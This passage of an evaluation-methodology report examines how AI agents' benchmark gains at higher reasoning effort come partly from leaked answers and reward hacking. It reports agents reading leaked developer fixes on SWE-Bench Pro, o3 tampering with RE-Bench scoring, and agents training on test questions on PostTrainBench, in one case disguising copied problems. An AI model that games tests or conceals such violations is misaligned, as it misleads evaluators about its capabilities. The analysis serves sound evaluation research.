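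AI4AI-Bench has no experiment like this one, which changes what the agent tries without changing how much it reasons. The result suggests that some of an agent's planning problems come from habits that a page of advice can correct without more effort. But the guide also contained useful knowledge about Kaggle, such as which validation method to use, so the gain did not come only from better planning. The noise estimate is also weak because it comes from repeated runs in only two of the competitions.

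## Score gains from leaked answers and flawed scoring

At higher effort, agents search more widely and sometimes find a leaked answer or a scoring flaw, either of which can raise their score without better research. The clearest evidence comes from a software benchmark whose files contained the known fixes. Agents consulted the fixes far more often at higher effort, and about three fifths of the average gain from effort disappeared in a corrected version of the benchmark. Agents also cheat on RE-Bench and PostTrainBench, but that evidence comes from comparisons between models, not effort settings.

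### Software tasks that came with the answers

The original files for each SWE-Bench Pro task could include the fix that the project's developers later made. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol consulted this fix on 15.9% of 44 tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort. Their corrected version of the benchmark removes the fixes and blocks most internet access. At extra high effort, the model solved 77.3% of the tasks in the original version and 59.1% in the corrected one, the same share as at low effort.

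The table shows how much each model gained between low effort and its highest tested setting, in percentage points.

| Model | Gain in the original version | Gain in the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| Inkling | 47.7 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.0 | 18.2 |
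| Average | 28.9 | 11.0 |

The correction made almost no difference at low effort, where the seven models together solved 156 of 308 tasks in the original version and 153 in the corrected one. At the highest settings, the total fell from 245 to 187. GLM-5.2, an eighth model with no low setting, also solved fewer tasks at its highest setting after the correction. Each model ran each task only once, so any single model's result is uncertain, but a drop in all eight is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

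The leaked fixes may not account for the whole difference, because the corrected version also blocks documentation that a human engineer might look up. Even with the internet mostly blocked, Sol tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra high effort, compared with 9.1% at low effort. These attempts failed but still cost money, which could push a run over the $5 limit.

Sol also read many fixes it didn't need. At extra high effort, it read the fix on 33 tasks, but only eight tasks went from solved to unsolved in the corrected version. On one task, Sol wrote a working repair for $0.19 with reasoning set to none. At extra high effort, it did the same work, then found the developers' fix and submitted that instead, for $1.00. Both runs passed, so readers can't tell from the score alone which one submitted the developers' fix.

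### How to score a run that used a leaked answer

An evaluator who detects such a run can accept the result, count it as a failure, or remove the leak and run the task again. For Sol, this choice determines whether more effort appears to improve the score. The ranges in the second row are calculated from the number of runs in which the model consulted a fix.

| Treatment of runs that consulted the fix | Low effort | Extra high effort |
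|---|---|---|
| Accept the result | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Count as failures | 45.5% to 61.4% | 25.0% at most |
| Remove the fix and run again | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Higher effort raises the score under the first rule, lowers it under the second and makes no difference under the third. Counting the runs as failures underestimates Sol's ability, because Sol could have solved many of those tasks anyway, but it reasonably measures how often Sol solves a task without looking at the answer. A new run without the fix is the best guide to ability, but the evaluator has to know where the leak is.

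METR (2026) faced the same choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and concluded that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's full chain of thought, but the company's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post.

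METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR does not consider its test reliable for time horizons that long.

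The two time horizon estimates, 11.3 hours and 270 hours, differ by a factor of about 24, but the underlying success rates probably differ much less. If success falls with task length as quickly for Sol as it did for o3 (b = 0.92 in METR's curve), the lower estimate implies 58% success on an eight-hour task and the higher one implies 96%. METR's longest tasks take people about a day, so the higher estimate mostly reflects a shortage of tasks that the model fails.

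### Reward hacking on RE-Bench

OpenAI reported that o3 hacked RE-Bench's kernel task in 5 of 24 runs, compared with about 1% of runs across all of METR's tasks. On another RE-Bench task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, METR found reward hacking in almost every run.

In December 2025, a participant in a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated the fine-tuning task with o3. A language-model judge flagged all ten runs for cheating. Spelling out the rules or presenting the task as a request from a colleague did not help. When the prompt included a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, the judge flagged only three of ten runs, and in the other seven the model tried genuine ways to speed up training.

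A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test), although the participant had checked the judge on only a few examples. The drop suggests that a lack of legitimate ideas was not the only reason o3 cheated. It also means that one sentence in a prompt could change a model's score on this task more than switching to another model often does.

METR's rule of scoring hacks as zero matters most when METR keeps the best of several runs. If 5 in 24 kernel runs involve tampering and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs does is

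1 − (19 / 24)ᵏ

The chance that at least one run is hacked is 61% for four runs and 98% for sixteen, the number of half-hour runs that fit in an eight-hour budget. Tampering on this task produced implausibly high scores, so picking the highest-scoring run without a check would usually select a hacked one. If hacked runs score zero, the best honest run is selected instead, and the agent loses only the hacked attempts.

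The rule has a larger effect when nearly every run is a hack. On the fine-tuning task, o3 would score close to zero no matter how well it could speed up code, because it had almost no runs without cheating to count. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so one near-zero score could noticeably lower a model's average. A model that cheats often can therefore look worse at research engineering than it is, or much better if METR misses the cheating.

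### The audit of PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the code and training data of a group of newly tested agents on PostTrainBench. The audit produced 23 flags for rule violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring agent, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Most flags were for training on test questions, close copies of them, or data built around them. Kimi K2.5 also submitted a ready-made model after its own training attempts failed.

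A flagged run receives the untrained model's score. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags came from the Python programming test, which it attempted 12 times. If each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of those attempts earned no credit for training. Perfect scores on those eight runs would have raised its overall average of 23.2% by about six points. Its actual lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received no flags, was 1.6 points.

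Opus 4.6 therefore came first despite the penalty. It would probably have scored higher if it had followed the rules, because even basic training usually beats the untrained model. But a contaminated run can't show what one that followed the rules would have scored. The judge may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that broke no rules.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts. The audit supports this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high as Opus 4.6 and was never flagged, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored only about 10% but broke the rules. Those two had 28 runs each, a third as many as Opus 4.6, so the raw counts exaggerate how much Opus 4.6 stood out. Opus 4.6 did show more skill at hiding a violation in at least one run, where it disguised copied test problems.

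More reasoning could reduce some violations and increase others. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test because it did not detect that data labelled for training were the test questions. More careful checking might have prevented that. But more reasoning also fills the context faster, so an agent is more likely to lose track of a rule, as this model probably did in one long run.

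Violations could therefore distort the comparison between effort settings. Each setting has 12 function-calling runs, and this test carries about 7.5% of the total weight. If a run that would have scored 90% is flagged, the overall average falls by

0.075 × (90 − 1.5) / 12 ≈ 0.55 points

GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score dropped by 2.5 points from medium to high effort, which five more flags at high effort would be enough to explain. Rank and colleagues do not report flags by effort, so this is only a possibility. A difference in flags is less likely to explain the four points that GPT-5.3 Codex gained at high effort, because that model had only one substantive flag in the audit.

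### Benchmarks built from papers and competitions

PaperBench and MLE-bench are exposed to a similar problem, because many published papers have public code and many old Kaggle contests have public solutions. If agents search for existing answers more often at higher effort, some of the rise in their scores could come from finding those answers. The top entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard, which is marked for using leaked test labels, scored 7.6 points higher than the best published result without that mark.

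The results from SWE-Bench Pro do not show how large this effect is in machine learning research. An agent can submit a known software fix immediately as a complete answer. A winning Kaggle solution may still need old software, a different GPU and several hours of training, and a paper's code may not run at all. Finding such material could keep an agent from choosing a poor approach, but the agent would still need to debug.

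Sun and colleagues' design would also work for research benchmarks. An evaluator could run the same agent at low and high effort, with and without access to published solutions, and compare how much the extra effort raises the score in each case. If every run allowed access, a higher score at high effort could reflect better planning, better searching for answers or both. OpenAI already does part of this. Its later PaperBench tests give agents no web access, and it reported o3's results on some cybersecurity tests only without browsing.

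GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench barely changed when Chan and colleagues disguised the contest descriptions, which is some direct evidence that contamination did not produce the early scores. But a reasoning model might recognise a famous contest from its data, so this result can't rule out that memorisation explains part of o1-preview's lead.

Substantial gains also remain under stricter scoring. The GPT models' average score on AI4AI-Bench roughly doubled with more reasoning effort, even though agents could not access the final evaluator. On PaperBench, known rule violations were rare and scored zero, so they can't explain why o1's score nearly doubled when it could no longer quit early. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every CORE-Bench task that remained after Nadgir and colleagues removed the leaked answers.

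Higher effort also helps on software tasks that are less likely to have published fixes. DeepSWE describes its tasks as original. With two attempts per task, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on them was about 20 points higher at extra high effort than at low, but the model gained nothing from higher effort on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Extra reasoning may help more on DeepSWE because its tasks are long. The DeepSWE estimate is also more reliable than one based on 44 single runs, because it uses four runs per setting.

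Hidden evaluators and clean reruns prevent an agent from tampering with the final score, but they can't correct a measure that rewards the wrong thing. On AI4AI-Bench's image-generation task, for example, the best run tripled the aesthetic score. The gain could come from much better images or from images that exploit quirks in the scoring method. Human ratings would help distinguish the two.
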